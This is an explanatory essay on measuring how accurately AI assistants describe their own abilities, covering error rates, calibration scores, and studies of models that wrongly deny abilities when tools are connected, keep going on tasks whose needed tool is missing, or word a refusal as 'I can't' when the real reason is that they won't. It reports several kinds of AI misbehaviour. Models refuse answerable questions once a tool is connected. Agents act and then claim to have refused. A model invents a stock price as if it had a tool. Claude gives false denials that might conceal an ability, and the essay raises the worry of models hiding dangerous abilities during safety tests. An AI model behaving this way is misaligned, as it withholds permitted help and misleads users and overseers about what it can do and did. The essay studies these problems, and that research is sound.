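Once the tester has decided which tasks the assistant can do, she can calculate two error rates. Among the tasks the assistant can do, the false denial rate is the share for which it says "I can't". Among the tasks it cannot do, the false claim rate is the share for which it says "I can". If she asked about each task ten times, a task for which the assistant said "I can't" three times counts as 0.3 of a denial.

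Here is an invented example with 100 tasks and one clear answer about each:

| | Says "I can" | Says "I can't" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can do the task | 56 | 14 | 70 |
| Cannot do the task | 18 | 12 | 30 |
| Total | 74 | 26 | 100 |

The false denial rate is 14/70, or 20% (95% interval about 12% to 31%), and the false claim rate is 18/30, or 60% (95% interval about 42% to 75%). Both estimates are rough because there are so few tasks.

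A user who has just heard "I can't" needs to know what share of the assistant's denials are false. Here, 14 of 26 are false, or 54%, even though the assistant denies only a fifth of what it can do.

The share of denials that are false depends on the mix of tasks. Suppose the assistant keeps the same two error rates but can do only 30 of the 100 tasks. It will make six false denials and 28 true ones, so only 18% of its denials will be false. A tester who fills her list with easy tasks will make denials look less trustworthy than one who picks hard tasks.

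Overall accuracy is a poor summary. The assistant in the table is right about 56 + 12 = 68 tasks, or 68%. A program that always printed "I can" would be right about 70, with a false denial rate of zero and a false claim rate of 100%. Zeng and colleagues correct for this by subtracting the score of a dummy predictor, which uses only the overall pattern of the model's behavior and, for yes-or-no questions, always gives the most common answer. The difference, which they call "skill", is 0.68 − 0.70 = −0.02 in this example. Judged by accuracy alone, the assistant's statements are therefore a slightly worse guide to which tasks it can do than always assuming it can. They still contain some information, because the assistant says "I can" to 80% of the tasks it can do and 60% of those it cannot.

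The same caution applies to published scores. *AwarenessBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) asks a model whether it knows how to solve each problem. Its "knowledge boundary" score is the share of questions on which the model's yes-or-no reply matches its result. The questions come from very difficult tests, and a model that failed 90% of them could score 90% by always saying "no". The benchmark asks for this judgment after the model has answered, so the score measures how well a model assesses a finished answer. Predictions made in advance could be more or less accurate.

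### Measuring inconsistency

Inconsistency should be measured separately from accuracy, because an assistant can give the same wrong answer every time. If the assistant answers "yes" with probability *q*, two independent answers disagree with probability 2*q*(1 − *q*), because "yes" then "no" and "no" then "yes" each have probability *q*(1 − *q*). At *q* = 0.8 the result is 0.32, so about a third of pairs disagree. The maximum is 0.5, when "yes" and "no" are equally likely.

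The same disagreement rate can occur with very different error rates. If the assistant says it has an ability 80% of the time (*q* = 0.8), it is wrong 20% of the time if it has the ability and 80% of the time if it doesn't.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) uses a related formula to measure the consistency of task results: (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the success rate. The score is 1 when every run has the same result and 0 when the runs split evenly. For yes-or-no answers, it equals 1 minus twice the probability that two answers disagree. At *q* = 0.8, two answers agree 68% of the time but the score is 0.36, so the score and the agreement rate are not interchangeable.

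The tester should calculate disagreement separately for each wording. Suppose an assistant always says "yes" to "Can you make an image?" and always says "no" to "Are you able to create pictures?" Disagreement within each wording is zero, so the answers differ because of the wording, not chance. If she pooled equal numbers of answers to the two questions, she would get *q* = 0.5 and might conclude that the assistant answers at random.

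### Scoring confidence estimates

A tester can ask the model for a confidence estimate, its stated probability of success, on each task and compare the estimates with the results. This allows a more precise answer than "I can" or "I can't" for a task that the model completes six times in ten.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the result, where a success counts as 1 and a failure as 0. Lower scores are better, and a model that always says 50% scores 0.25. The score is a proper scoring rule, so a model gets the best expected score by stating the true probability.

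Expected calibration error (ECE) measures calibration, or how closely a model's stated probabilities match its actual success rates. The tester groups the estimates into bins, often ten of equal width, and finds the absolute difference between the average estimate and the actual success rate in each bin. ECE is the average of these differences, weighted by the number of tasks in each bin. If a bin contains 20 tasks, each with an estimate of 80%, and the model passes 12 of them, the difference for that bin is 20 percentage points.

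AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures discrimination, or how well the estimates separate successes from failures. It is the probability that a randomly chosen success got a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The formula in *Defining AI Agents* (2026) gives no credit for ties, so a model that stated the same probability for every task would get 0 instead of the usual 0.5.

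A model can be well calibrated and still discriminate poorly. In this invented example, two models each attempt ten tasks, pass seven and fail three:

| | Estimates | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70% for every task | 0 | 0.5 | 0.21 |
| Model B | 90% for the seven it passes, 60% for the three it fails | 0.25 | 1 | 0.115 |

Model A is perfectly calibrated. From its estimates, a user can expect three failures in ten but can't tell which tasks will fail. Model B's estimates are too high for the tasks it fails, but a user who gave it only tasks rated above 75% would avoid every failure. Model B has the better Brier score because the score reflects both calibration and discrimination.

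Calibration is also easier to repair. If a tester knows how often a model succeeds when it says 60%, she can replace the 60% with the actual success rate. But this correction can't distinguish between tasks that received the same estimate. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) report that recalibration cut a coding agent's ECE from 0.42 to 0.01, although its original estimates had an AUROC of only 0.58. With 100 tasks, the 95% interval for that AUROC ran from 0.46 to 0.70, which includes the chance level of 0.50, so the test couldn't show whether the estimates separated successes from failures better than chance.

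Published scores can run in either direction. *Defining AI Agents* and *AwarenessBench* both subtract ECE from 1, so a higher number is better there.

A confidence estimate is a prediction only if the model hasn't already done the task. A reasoning model, which writes out hidden working before it replies, can solve a short problem in that working and then report how it went. Barkan and colleagues told their models not to solve the problem, and for the short tasks they also set the budget for hidden reasoning to zero. They acknowledge this as a limitation, since people normally use these models with reasoning switched on. For predictions about coding tasks, Kaddour and colleagues let their agent read the project's files before giving an estimate, but didn't let it change them or run any code.

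Whether to turn off a chatbot's reasoning and tools during a test depends on what the tester wants to know. If she wants to measure how well the model predicts its own success, she has to stop it from trying the task first. She should leave reasoning and tools on if she wants to know whether a customer can rely on the assistant's answer. An assistant that tries its image tool before answering "yes, I can" has better grounds for its answer, and the tester should record that it checked.

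## How connected tools change what a model says it can do

Several models stop answering many questions they can answer on their own once a related tool is available, and sometimes they say that they can't help. For example, a model that can name the planet closest to the Sun might not do so after a developer connects a tool for looking up astronomical data. The model can still answer the question, because connecting a tool should only add to what it can do.

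Paturi and colleagues measured this effect with 500 pairs of questions, 50 in each of ten subject areas, each with one tool. The first question in a pair needed the tool. For example, "What is the current weather in Paris?" needs a weather lookup. The second was on the same subject, but a model could answer it from its training, such as which layer of the atmosphere contains most weather.

The researchers asked six models this second question under three conditions: with no tool, with the tool connected, and with the tool connected and a call to it already in the conversation. They didn't tell the models to use the tool or to avoid it.

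| | Correct, no tool | Correct, tool connected | Tool called when connected | Correct, after an earlier tool call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 99.4% | 23.4% | 7.8% | 39.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.6% | 59.4% | 19.4% | 56.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.8% | 65.6% | 26.0% | 63.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94.8% | 38.0% | 76.0% | 65.2% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 95.8% | 94.6% | 2.4% | 94.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 99.6% | 100.0% | 16.0% | 99.2% |

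Across all six models, correct answers fell from 98.2% to 63.5% when the tool was connected. General capability doesn't explain which models were affected. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest of the three Gemini models, lost about a third of its correct answers, while the much smaller GPT-OSS 20B lost almost none.

Paturi and colleagues suggest that some models treat the tool's function as a limit on what they may answer. They point out that the damage was greatest when the question was closest to that function. With a tool for definite integrals connected, the median model answered only 37% of questions about indefinite integrals. Questions about units of measurement don't fit this explanation well. "How many metres are in one kilometre?" is about as close to a unit converter's function as a question can get, yet the median model answered 91% of the questions in this area, the highest of the ten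 areas. Perhaps the converter could answer some of these questions, so a model that called it needlessly still got them right.

### Denials and other failures

The experiment scored only whether the final reply contained the right answer, so a wrong fact, a failed tool call and an "I can't" all counted the same. One published example is clearly a denial. Without a tool, Flash-Lite correctly identified an anemometer, the instrument that measures wind speed. With the weather lookup connected, it replied that it could only provide weather information, even though the lookup didn't prevent it from naming an instrument.

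Flash-Lite lost 380 answers it had got right without the tool, but it called the tool in only 39 trials, so at least 341 of the losses happened without a tool call. Most of these were presumably denials, because the questions were easy and the researchers describe Flash-Lite as declining about three in four. By the same arithmetic, at least 105 of Gemini 2.5 Flash's 202 losses and 41 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 171 involved no tool call.

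Llama mostly failed in a different way. It lost 289 answers but called the tool in 380 trials, so every loss could have involved a needless call. The tool usually had nothing useful to return, and a user would have seen a wrong or muddled reply more often than a denial. Across all six models, at least 489 of the 1,056 lost answers (46%) involved no tool call. The published figures don't allow a closer count of explicit denials.

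Two undated threads on Google's developer forum show such denials, both from an older Gemini Pro model. In *Gemini Pro function calling and normal question response do not work simultaneously*, a developer connected a tool and then asked general questions. The model replied that it could not fulfill the request because "the available tools lack the desired functionality".

In *Gemini Pro function call tooling errors*, another developer got the same sentence in about one try out of five, this time for a prompt that the connected tool could handle. The model called the same tool for the same prompt on the other tries, so this denial looks entirely false. Both reports are unverified anecdotes, but they suggest that the anemometer reply was not limited to one benchmark.

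### After an earlier tool call

An example of a tool's proper use might help a model that misjudges what the tool is for. When the conversation already contained such an example, models recovered 410 of the 1,056 correct answers they had lost when the tool was first connected. But they also got 232 answers wrong that had stayed correct at that point.

The net effect depended on the model. Llama recovered 165 answers and lost 31, and Flash-Lite recovered 99 and lost 21. Gemini 2.5 Pro recovered 74 and lost 86, so its overall score fell by only 2.4 percentage points even though 160 of its answers changed between right and wrong.

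The 410 recovered answers also show that the model could answer those questions with the tool connected, which a success without the tool doesn't prove. In each case, the model answered the same question with the same tool connected, and only the earlier conversation was different.

Each question was run only once per condition, so some of these recoveries and new losses are probably due to chance. But chance can't explain the main result, Flash-Lite's drop from 497 correct answers out of 500 to 117.

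### What a short instruction changed

Paturi and colleagues then added a four-sentence instruction to the system prompt and repeated the experiment. They told the models that tools are optional and narrow, and that their availability "does not limit your general knowledge". If a tool didn't suit the question, the model should answer directly instead of refusing.

| | Tool not needed: before → after | Tool needed: before → after |
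|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 23.4% → 64.4% | 78.8% → 95.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.4% → 93.8% | 98.6% → 94.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.6% → 93.4% | 95.4% → 86.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 38.0% → 83.6% | 35.0% → 87.2% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 94.6% → 95.2% | 84.6% → 79.8% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 100.0% → 97.6% | 86.0% → 85.4% |

On questions that didn't need the tool, the average rose from 63.5% to 88.0%, recovering about 70% of the loss. A few lines of text couldn't have taught the models geography or chemistry, so the result supports the view that they already had the answers and were treating the tool as a restriction.

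With the instruction, four of the six models did worse on questions that needed the tool. The reason is clear for GPT-OSS 20B, which called the tool in 72.4% of trials, down from 94.4%. It is less clear for Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose correct answers fell by 8.6 points although it called the tool as often as before. Flash-Lite and Llama improved whether or not the question needed the tool. An operator whose model resembles GPT-OSS 20B would gain almost nothing from the instruction and would get worse results on questions that need the tool, so it makes sense to test the instruction on the model first.

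### How far the result carries

One of the six models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, also graded every reply. Bias toward its own family would have raised the Gemini scores, but three of the four models whose scores fell sharply were Gemini models. A more serious limit is that each test involved a single tool, while a commercial assistant may have dozens. A model with a weather lookup, a calculator and a web search may or may not be less likely to respond as if any one of them were all it could do.

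The models are also no longer new. In a forum post titled *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite retirement date*, a developer notes that one Google page gave October 20, 2026 as the retirement date for the worst-affected model, while another gave no date.

Some evidence from later models points the same way. In *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, Zeng, You and colleagues (2026) gave models grade-school math problems with and without a tool. On problems that each model usually solved unaided, accuracy fell from 99.3% to 95.0% for GPT-5.2 and from 98.0% to 86.5% for Gemini 3 when the tool was connected. Part of the drop may come from how the researchers chose the problems. They picked ones the model had just done well on without the tool, and scores on such problems tend to be lower in a second round. They also didn't separate denials from wrong answers. It is unclear whether the newest models still say "I can only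 provide weather information".

### When the needed tool is missing

A model can also behave as if it had a tool it lacks. The LessWrong post *how do you know an llm actually used its tools* describes a model with no tools that was asked for Apple's stock price. In its reasoning, it checked whether it had a tool for stock prices, concluded that it did, and reported a price of $193.67. Llama 4, given the same prompt, said it had no access to live market data.

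Tests of whether models leave irrelevant tools alone can reward false denials. Zeng, You and colleagues used a standard benchmark, BFCL, to test this. A model passes if it makes no tool call, even if it only explains that the tool is irrelevant. Flash-Lite's anemometer reply, "I can only provide weather information", would pass. Training a model to score well on such a test could therefore lead to more false denials.

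Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, studied missing tools on a larger scale. They took tasks from four existing benchmarks and had three strong models solve them. They treated any tool that appeared in every successful solution as critical and removed it. This gave them 1,036 tasks that should have been impossible. Two people checked a sample of 283 and confirmed that 268 were impossible.

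Each model's instructions were to judge first whether the available tools were sufficient, and to reply with "STOP" and a reason if they weren't. The "false continue rate" is the share of impossible tasks on which the model carried on. GPT-5.5 had the lowest rate, at 23.5%, followed by GPT-OSS-120B at 24.3%. DeepSeek-V4-Pro continued on 54.6% and DeepSeek-V4-Flash on 55.4%. The five Qwen3.5 models ranged from 44.7% for the largest to 73.9% for the smallest.

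A model that carries on without a tool may still be able to do the task. The instructions also forbade models to replace a missing tool with their own knowledge, so a model that lost its calculator and did the sum itself would count as a failure even if the sum was right. The researchers checked 100 of these cases by hand, and in 91 the model had given a final answer without calling any of the required tools. They suspect that models had memorized answers from public benchmarks.

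It is unclear from the paper how many of the answers were right. For all nine models, the number of impossible tasks listed as "correctly completed" equals the number of false continues (223 for GPT-5.5). But the paper's definition of token costs describes the same runs as ending in failure, which contradicts that label.

A false claim is more likely on τ-bench, one of the four benchmarks, where the agent serves customers of a shop or an airline. The agent can't change a booking without the booking tool, however much it knows. False continue rates on τ-bench ranged from 25.2% for GPT-OSS-120B to 99.1% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

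Having one model plan and another carry out the plan sharply reduced how often the systems continued with impossible tasks. Cheng, Cai and colleagues tried eight such pairings, which continued on between 2.6% and 19.6% of impossible tasks. But they ran the pairings only on impossible tasks, so a system that replied "STOP" to everything would have scored a perfect 0%. This test therefore doesn't show whether the pairs were better at judging which tasks they could do or just denied more.

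*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids that problem by giving each agent two versions of every task. The agent should act in one version, but a small change in the other means it should stop or ask. An agent earns credit only if it handles both correctly, so always refusing scores zero. In the category where the change removes a needed capability from the tools, Gemini 3.1 Pro got 96.7% of pairs right, GPT-5.5 75.4% and GPT-5.1 40.5%. These figures are rough because each category had fewer than 40 pairs and each agent attempted each task once.

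GPT-5.5 failed to stop on about 22% of the impossible tasks whose possible versions it completed. That is close to its 23.5% in the other study, which used different tasks and instructions. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 stopped every time. Noticing a missing tool was the easiest of the eight categories in *AgentAbstain*. Agents did far worse, for example, when their sources conflicted.

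Liu and colleagues also found that agents sometimes carried out an action and then said they had refused. This happened on 2.6% of the tasks where agents should have stopped. A user who trusted such a message would believe that no transfer or cancellation had happened.

### Deciding when to search

An assistant with a working tool may use it in one conversation and not in the next. On January 3, 2026, hours after the United States captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, the magazine Wired asked several chatbots why it had happened. Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro* quotes Wired as saying it used the free, default versions shortly before 9 am Eastern time. ChatGPT replied, "That didn't happen." Marcus's *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news* reports that Perplexity, a search product built on AI models, also got it wrong, but Claude and Google's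 chatbot did not.

Two days later, the Tow Center, which studies digital journalism at Columbia University, asked ChatGPT the same question. This time ChatGPT searched the web and gave the right answer.

Wired had said the wrong answers were expected because the model's training data ended in September 2024. The Tow Center disagreed in CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026). OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so the age of its training data can't explain why one answer was wrong and the other right. The Tow Center concluded that ChatGPT is inconsistent about when it searches.

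That is the most likely explanation, though it rests on one published answer from each day. OpenAI may have changed the product between the two dates, or the two testers may have had different versions or settings. If ChatGPT did search on January 3, it may have found less than it would have two days later.

ChatGPT's answers in the two tests didn't describe its abilities. It denied an event, which doesn't count as a false denial or a false claim of an ability. But the mechanism can easily make an assistant seem to contradict itself about what it can do. For each question, the model (or a separate program that routes requests) either starts a search or doesn't. The answer comes from that day's news if there is a search, and otherwise from training text in which Maduro is still president. A user who sees both answers may conclude that the assistant gained the ability to search in between,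 when it could search both times but did so only once.

Models differ widely in how often they search. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) sent the same 1,000 user prompts to four models that could search. GPT-5.3-chat searched on 140 of them, DeepSeek-v4-flash on 584, Grok-4.3 on 766 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 825.

The operator's instructions explain part of the difference. When the researchers gave o4-mini, an older OpenAI model, the search instructions written for GPT-5.3-chat, it made 478 searches instead of 634. That is still more than three times as many as GPT-5.3-chat made under the same instructions, so most of the gap came from differences between the models.

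The wording of a question can also affect whether a model searches the web. In *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?*, Pathirage and Srijomkwan (2026) asked models about news from November 2025, too recent to be in their training data. Grok 4 Fast searched for 99% of the questions that contained a time word such as "recent" or "2025", but only 77% of those that didn't. For GPT-5 mini, the figures were 98% and 82%. Wired's question, "Why did the U.S. invade Venezuela and capture its leader Nicolás Maduro?", contains no time word. That may have made a search less likely, although nobody has tested this on the version of ChatGPT that Wired used.

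Mistral Small came closest to a false denial. Every question in the test offered "Not enough information to answer" as an option, and every model could search. Mistral Small answered 152 of 191 news questions without searching, and chose that option on 90 of them. It searched on the other 39 and got 38 right. On the 90 questions, it did lack the information it needed, but a search would probably have supplied the answer.

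The setup may have exaggerated the problem. The system prompt told Mistral Small to search only for current information or obscure facts. A second step converted the model's free-text answers into multiple-choice ones without access to the question. Pathirage and Srijomkwan also ran each question only once.

*Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (Cheng, Fan and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap between needing a tool and using it. The researchers judged whether a model needed a tool by how well that particular model performed, then checked whether it called one. Across four models, need and use disagreed in 26.5% to 54.0% of arithmetic cases and 30.8% to 41.8% of factual ones. The researchers attribute part of the mismatch to models that internally register the need for a tool but fail to call it. If that is right, teaching a model to recognize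 when it needs to search will not by itself stop it from answering "not enough information" when it has a search tool.

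## When "I can't" stands for "I won't"

Whether a chatbot claims to have an ability can depend on the subject of the request, even when the subject doesn't affect the ability. The clearest examples come from Anthropic's *Won't vs. Can't*, a 2025 post on the company's Alignment Science Blog.

Anthropic's researchers asked Claude 3 Sonnet whether it could draw various things in ASCII art (pictures made of typed characters). They told it to leave morality aside, said it didn't have to draw anything, and asked only whether it was "physically" able to. Claude said it could draw a cat, then drew one. When they asked about a bomb, it denied being able to draw with "ASCII characters or any other medium". It also said it could draw a mango, a cute puppy, a person skiing and two friends, but not death, a zombie puppy, tear gas or a person bullying another person.

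The researchers tested subjects in pairs, one pleasant and one unpleasant. About three quarters of the pairs split the expected way, and none split the other way. The researchers chose the published pairs from those that split and didn't say how many they had tried. But if the subject made no difference, a split would be equally likely to go either way, and all five published pairs would go the expected way only about 3% of the time (1/2⁵). So the pattern is probably real, although the post gives only one reply per subject.

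The "no" answers are false whether or not Claude could draw a convincing bomb, because it denied being able to draw in ASCII at all, and the cat it drew disproves that. Its answers also come close to an inconsistent self-report, since the same model claimed and denied the same general ability when only the subject changed. Claude even contradicted itself within the reply about two friends. It said it could generate ASCII art, then that it could not create images "in any way", and it had started another denial when it reached the length limit.

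### Searches and a missed click

Claude 3.5 Haiku rarely denied being able to draw, so the researchers instead asked it to "search top repo on Github about" various subjects. GitHub is a website where programmers share projects, or repositories. For "delicious fish", Haiku listed several projects. For "rotten fish", it apologized and said it could not search GitHub in real time. It also listed projects when asked about "goodness" and "robins singing", but said it could not search when asked about "badness" and "robins fighting". Again, some pairs showed no difference, but none reversed the pattern.

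These denials were true, because Haiku had no internet access. Its helpful replies were misleading, since it produced the lists from memory and a user could easily have taken them for search results. One entry, "Awesome Goodness", had the address of a project called just "awesome". Anthropic concludes that Haiku interpreted "search" loosely for subjects it was willing to discuss and strictly for those it preferred to avoid.

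Unpleasantness doesn't explain every pair. Haiku listed projects for "maggot lifecycle" but not for "maggots chowing down", and for nutritional supplements but not for magic potions. The first subject in each pair is more likely to be the topic of a software project, so Haiku may have said it couldn't search when it had few projects to list. Other Anthropic researchers found that the same model has a default "can't answer" response that weakens when the topic is familiar. That would fit this explanation, though nobody has tested the connection.

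The post's last example is an anecdote about an early version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that could operate a computer. For hours, a researcher had given fresh copies of it tasks such as editing spreadsheets and browsing Wikipedia. The researcher then asked a new copy to find photos of the researcher online, and it said it couldn't access the internet. When asked what would happen if it clicked on Firefox, it offered to demonstrate, but clicked on the text editor next to Firefox.

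The click may have been a cover-up or a miss, and one click isn't enough to tell which. The researcher says only that Claude had hit the right icon "every or almost every other time", so it may have missed before. Claude had also just written that it had no internet access, which could have influenced what it did next.

Anthropic makes no strong claim about how often Claude models behave like this, or why. The models all date from 2024, and the company notes that Claude 3.5 Sonnet did not deny that it could draw in ASCII. The post therefore shows that a subject can trigger a denial, but it is limited evidence about the Claude models people use today. Anthropic's wider concern is that a model might hide a dangerous ability during safety tests, which could lead a developer to release it without adequate safeguards.

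### How training data mixes the reasons

A chatbot may refuse a request because it lacks the ability or because a rule forbids it. *Cannot or Should Not?* (von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues, 2024) bases its classification of refusals on this difference. In a "cannot" refusal, the model lacks a skill, a piece of information or a means of output, as in "As an AI text model, I cannot draw pictures." "Should not" refusals cover requests that are illegal, dangerous, obscene or invasive of someone's privacy, and requests that the operator has forbidden.

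Chatbots often word a refusal as if they lacked the ability. In von Recum and colleagues' examples of "should not" refusals, the model typically answers with some version of "Sorry, I can't help with that", whether the user wants shoplifting tips, a counterfeit ID or song lyrics. In one example, a user asks for rap lyrics with a swear word in every line, and the model replies, "Sorry, I can't say that word", though it obviously could.

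The researchers collected 8,650 refusals from public datasets of the kind developers use for post-training, and had people label each one. The labelers gave 27.5% of the refusals more than one label. Some requests, such as asking a text-only model for an obscene picture, are ones the model both can't and shouldn't fulfill.

In other cases the labelers couldn't tell why the chatbot had refused. Many replies gave no reason, so the labelers had to guess from the request. When four people independently labeled 501 of the refusals, all four agreed on a single category in 27% of cases, while 10.2% of the refusals received four or more different categories. The researchers had chosen this sample for its variety, so it probably overstates how often labelers disagree. Language models did no better. The best one matched the majority's choice 52.1% of the time, and OpenAI's o1 often refused to classify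 the refusals.

More than half of the 8,650 refusals came from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of people's conversations with many chatbots. A new model trained on such conversations is also trained on other chatbots' statements about themselves.

Mixed training data could teach a model to give the wrong reason for refusing. Suppose a developer's raters see two replies to a request for a violent drawing. One is "I won't draw that because it's violent", and the other is "I can't create images", which is false. If the raters approve of any refusal, both replies earn the same reward. Now suppose that eight in ten of the model's refusals blame a missing ability, because that was the right answer in many harmless examples. Training will make the model refuse violent requests more often, but it won't change that proportion. When a user later asks about drawing a bomb, the subject will make a refusal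 more likely, and the refusal will usually blame a missing ability.

Son and colleagues found that models shift toward refusing in a similar way for unanswerable and objectionable requests, which makes this more plausible. It remains a hypothesis, because von Recum and colleagues studied the data and did not train a chatbot on it. To test it directly, researchers could train two copies of a model on the same refusals, one with accurate reasons and the other with mixed-up reasons, then ask both about cats and bombs.

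### Why Claude might have said it couldn't draw

Anthropic calls the replies "unfaithful explanations", meaning the stated reason misrepresents what caused the answer. The evidence for this is good. When the researchers changed only the subject, the answer changed, yet Claude's reply about the bomb cited a general lack of ability. But the label doesn't explain how the mismatch arose, and a model could produce one without any intention to mislead.

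Claude may have understood the request narrowly. This explanation fits "search" well, since the word can mean looking something up online or recalling it. It fits the bomb example poorly, because both the question and Claude's denial explicitly mentioned ASCII.

A learned phrase better explains the bomb case. All five published denials begin with the same words, "I do not actually have the capability to draw pictures". Three of the five "yes" replies also contain a disclaimer about making images, but they limit it to other kinds of picture or contradict it. Claude seems to have had a stock disclaimer for any question about drawing, and to have been more likely to apply it to ASCII art when the subject was unpleasant. The researchers suspect that the word "physically" left Claude unsure of its abilities, which would have given the subject more influence over its answer.

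A tester could check what triggers the denial by asking Claude to draw a bath bomb. If Claude is reacting to the word "bomb" rather than objecting to violence, it should sometimes say it can't draw that either. The tester could also ask for "rows of characters in the shape of a bomb". If words like "draw" and "picture" trigger the disclaimer, Claude should deny the ability less often with this wording, even though the subject is the same.

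The remaining possibility is deliberate concealment. The post opens with a parent who lied to a toddler, saying "We don't have any more raisins" when there were some left. To show that Claude did something similar, researchers would need evidence that it registered its ability to draw the bomb and denied that ability in order to mislead.

For the first part, researchers could look for activity inside the model that tracks whether it can do a task, confirm that this signal is accurate on other tasks, and see whether it indicates "can" when the model writes "can't". Even a clear signal would not be enough, because a model can contain correct information that its answer doesn't use, as in the "Norlandia" example.

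The second part requires showing that the denial depends on its expected effect. Researchers could tell the model in some conversations that the user will accept a plain "no", and in others that the user already has the model's earlier drawing of a bomb. A lie would be unnecessary in the first case and useless in the second, so a concealing model should deny the ability less often. This reasoning doesn't apply to a model repeating a stock phrase. Because any added sentence can shift a model's answers, the researchers would need to compare these results with conversations that contain an irrelevant sentence of similar length. Finding a plan to mislead the user in the model's hidden reasoning would also be strong evidence. Not finding one would prove less, because written reasoning can omit what caused an answer.

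A false denial alone barely helps to decide between these explanations, because it is also likely under the innocent ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an observer initially sees a 5% chance that a model conceals its abilities and a 95% chance that it uses a stock phrase. A concealing model would deny being able to draw a bomb 90% of the time, and a model with a stock phrase would do so 60% of the time. After one denial, the chance of concealment rises to about 7% (0.05 × 0.9 / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.6)).

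### "Learned incapacity" in one long conversation

Some denials seem to protect the company that made the chatbot. Lee (2025), in *State-Dependent Refusal and Learned Incapacity in RLHF-Aligned Language Models*, describes an 86-turn conversation in Korean with an unnamed commercial chatbot ("Model-Z"). (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is post-training that rewards the answers people prefer.) Lee uses "learned incapacity" to describe a model having a skill but learning to say it can't use it on certain subjects. The name comes from learned helplessness, in which people or animals that couldn't control unpleasant events stop trying, even once they could succeed.

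Model-Z gave detailed opinions on whether an AI hiring startup could succeed in South Korea. But when Lee suggested that it kept recommending its provider's paid API to raise profits, it replied that it lacked the information to judge. After Lee pointed out the contrast, it agreed that this was "an obvious inconsistency" from the outside. Lee infers that the refusals come from a constraint tied to the provider rather than a lack of ability.

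The inference is weak because the two tasks differ. Anyone can assess a startup's prospects from public information about the market, but whether a company trained its chatbot to push a product depends on private decisions, so the chatbot's "I don't have the information" may be true. Lee rejects this explanation as incomplete because Model-Z speculated freely about other companies. But none of the published examples show it judging another company's hidden motives from comparable evidence.

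A fairer test would show the model transcripts in which a chatbot keeps recommending its maker's paid service, and ask whether profit explains it. Half the transcripts would name the model's own provider and half a competitor. If the model accused only the competitor, it would be treating its provider differently on the same evidence. Lee mentions a similar informal observation, that other models refused less once somebody told them that Model-Z was not them.

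Lee also counts too many replies as a false "I can't". The category "functional refusal" includes replies such as "I am not allowed to answer this due to policy", which openly state a rule. It also includes a turn where Lee claimed to have worked out how to manipulate the inside of a language model and Model-Z replied that this was not true, which was a correction and probably a sound one.

The chatbot's admissions add little evidence. Lee deliberately pressured it by pointing out contradictions and proposing hidden rules for it to confirm, and it mostly called Lee's theories logical. Eventually it described the fictional Model-Z as "a tool for gaslighting all of humanity". A model asked to explain a long list of its supposed manipulations will tend to give a sinister explanation, whatever caused its earlier answers.

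Refusals also became more frequent as the conversation went on, which Lee links to accumulated pressure. But the questions turned toward the provider over the same period, and that could explain the increase. Lee also chose the conversations because they contained such refusals, so they can't show how common the pattern is.

The paper adds a formula for the tendency to refuse, 1/(1 + *e*^(−β(*A* − *C*))), where *A* is the pressure from training and policy, *C* is the model's competence, and β sets how much the difference between them matters. With β = 1, the tendency is 88% both for a model with *A* = 3 and *C* = 1 and for one with *A* = 2 and *C* = 0. The formula can give the same result for a capable model under heavy pressure and a less capable one under lighter pressure, so it can't be used to tell "won't" from "can't". Lee did not measure *A* or *C*, but estimated the gap between them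 from the labels on the 86 turns.

Lee presents the study as exploratory and makes no claim about causes, intent or other models. The study raises the reasonable question of whether chatbots claim ignorance more readily about their own makers, but one conversation, which Lee conducted, analyzed and translated alone, can't answer it.

### What developers ask of a model that declines

OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, increasingly addresses how a model should describe itself. An August 18 update added a section titled "Be clear about capabilities and limits", according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026). On October 29, the company reorganized the document around five values, as it announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. One is honesty and transparency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around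 Five Core Values* (2026) summarizes as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about.

A model that can draw a bomb but declines to would meet that standard by saying "I won't draw that", but not by saying it can't draw. Newsroom America's summary doesn't address whether the model must also explain why. The model could honestly say "I won't draw that, and I'd rather not go into why", and it may have good reason to, for instance when explaining would reveal an operator's confidential instructions. Inventing a technical limitation wouldn't be honest, because it gives the user a false reason.

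The October version also has a new section on human oversight. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, reports that the section asks the model to make its actions legible and flag its disagreements with decisions. A false "I can't" would work against both, because the people overseeing the model would mistake an objection for a missing ability.

Anthropic's equivalent of the Model Spec is called a constitution. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with the Model Spec's principles and rules of action. A model could give the same honest refusal under either approach, because a rule requires it under the Model Spec or because the model is supposed to care about honesty under the constitution.

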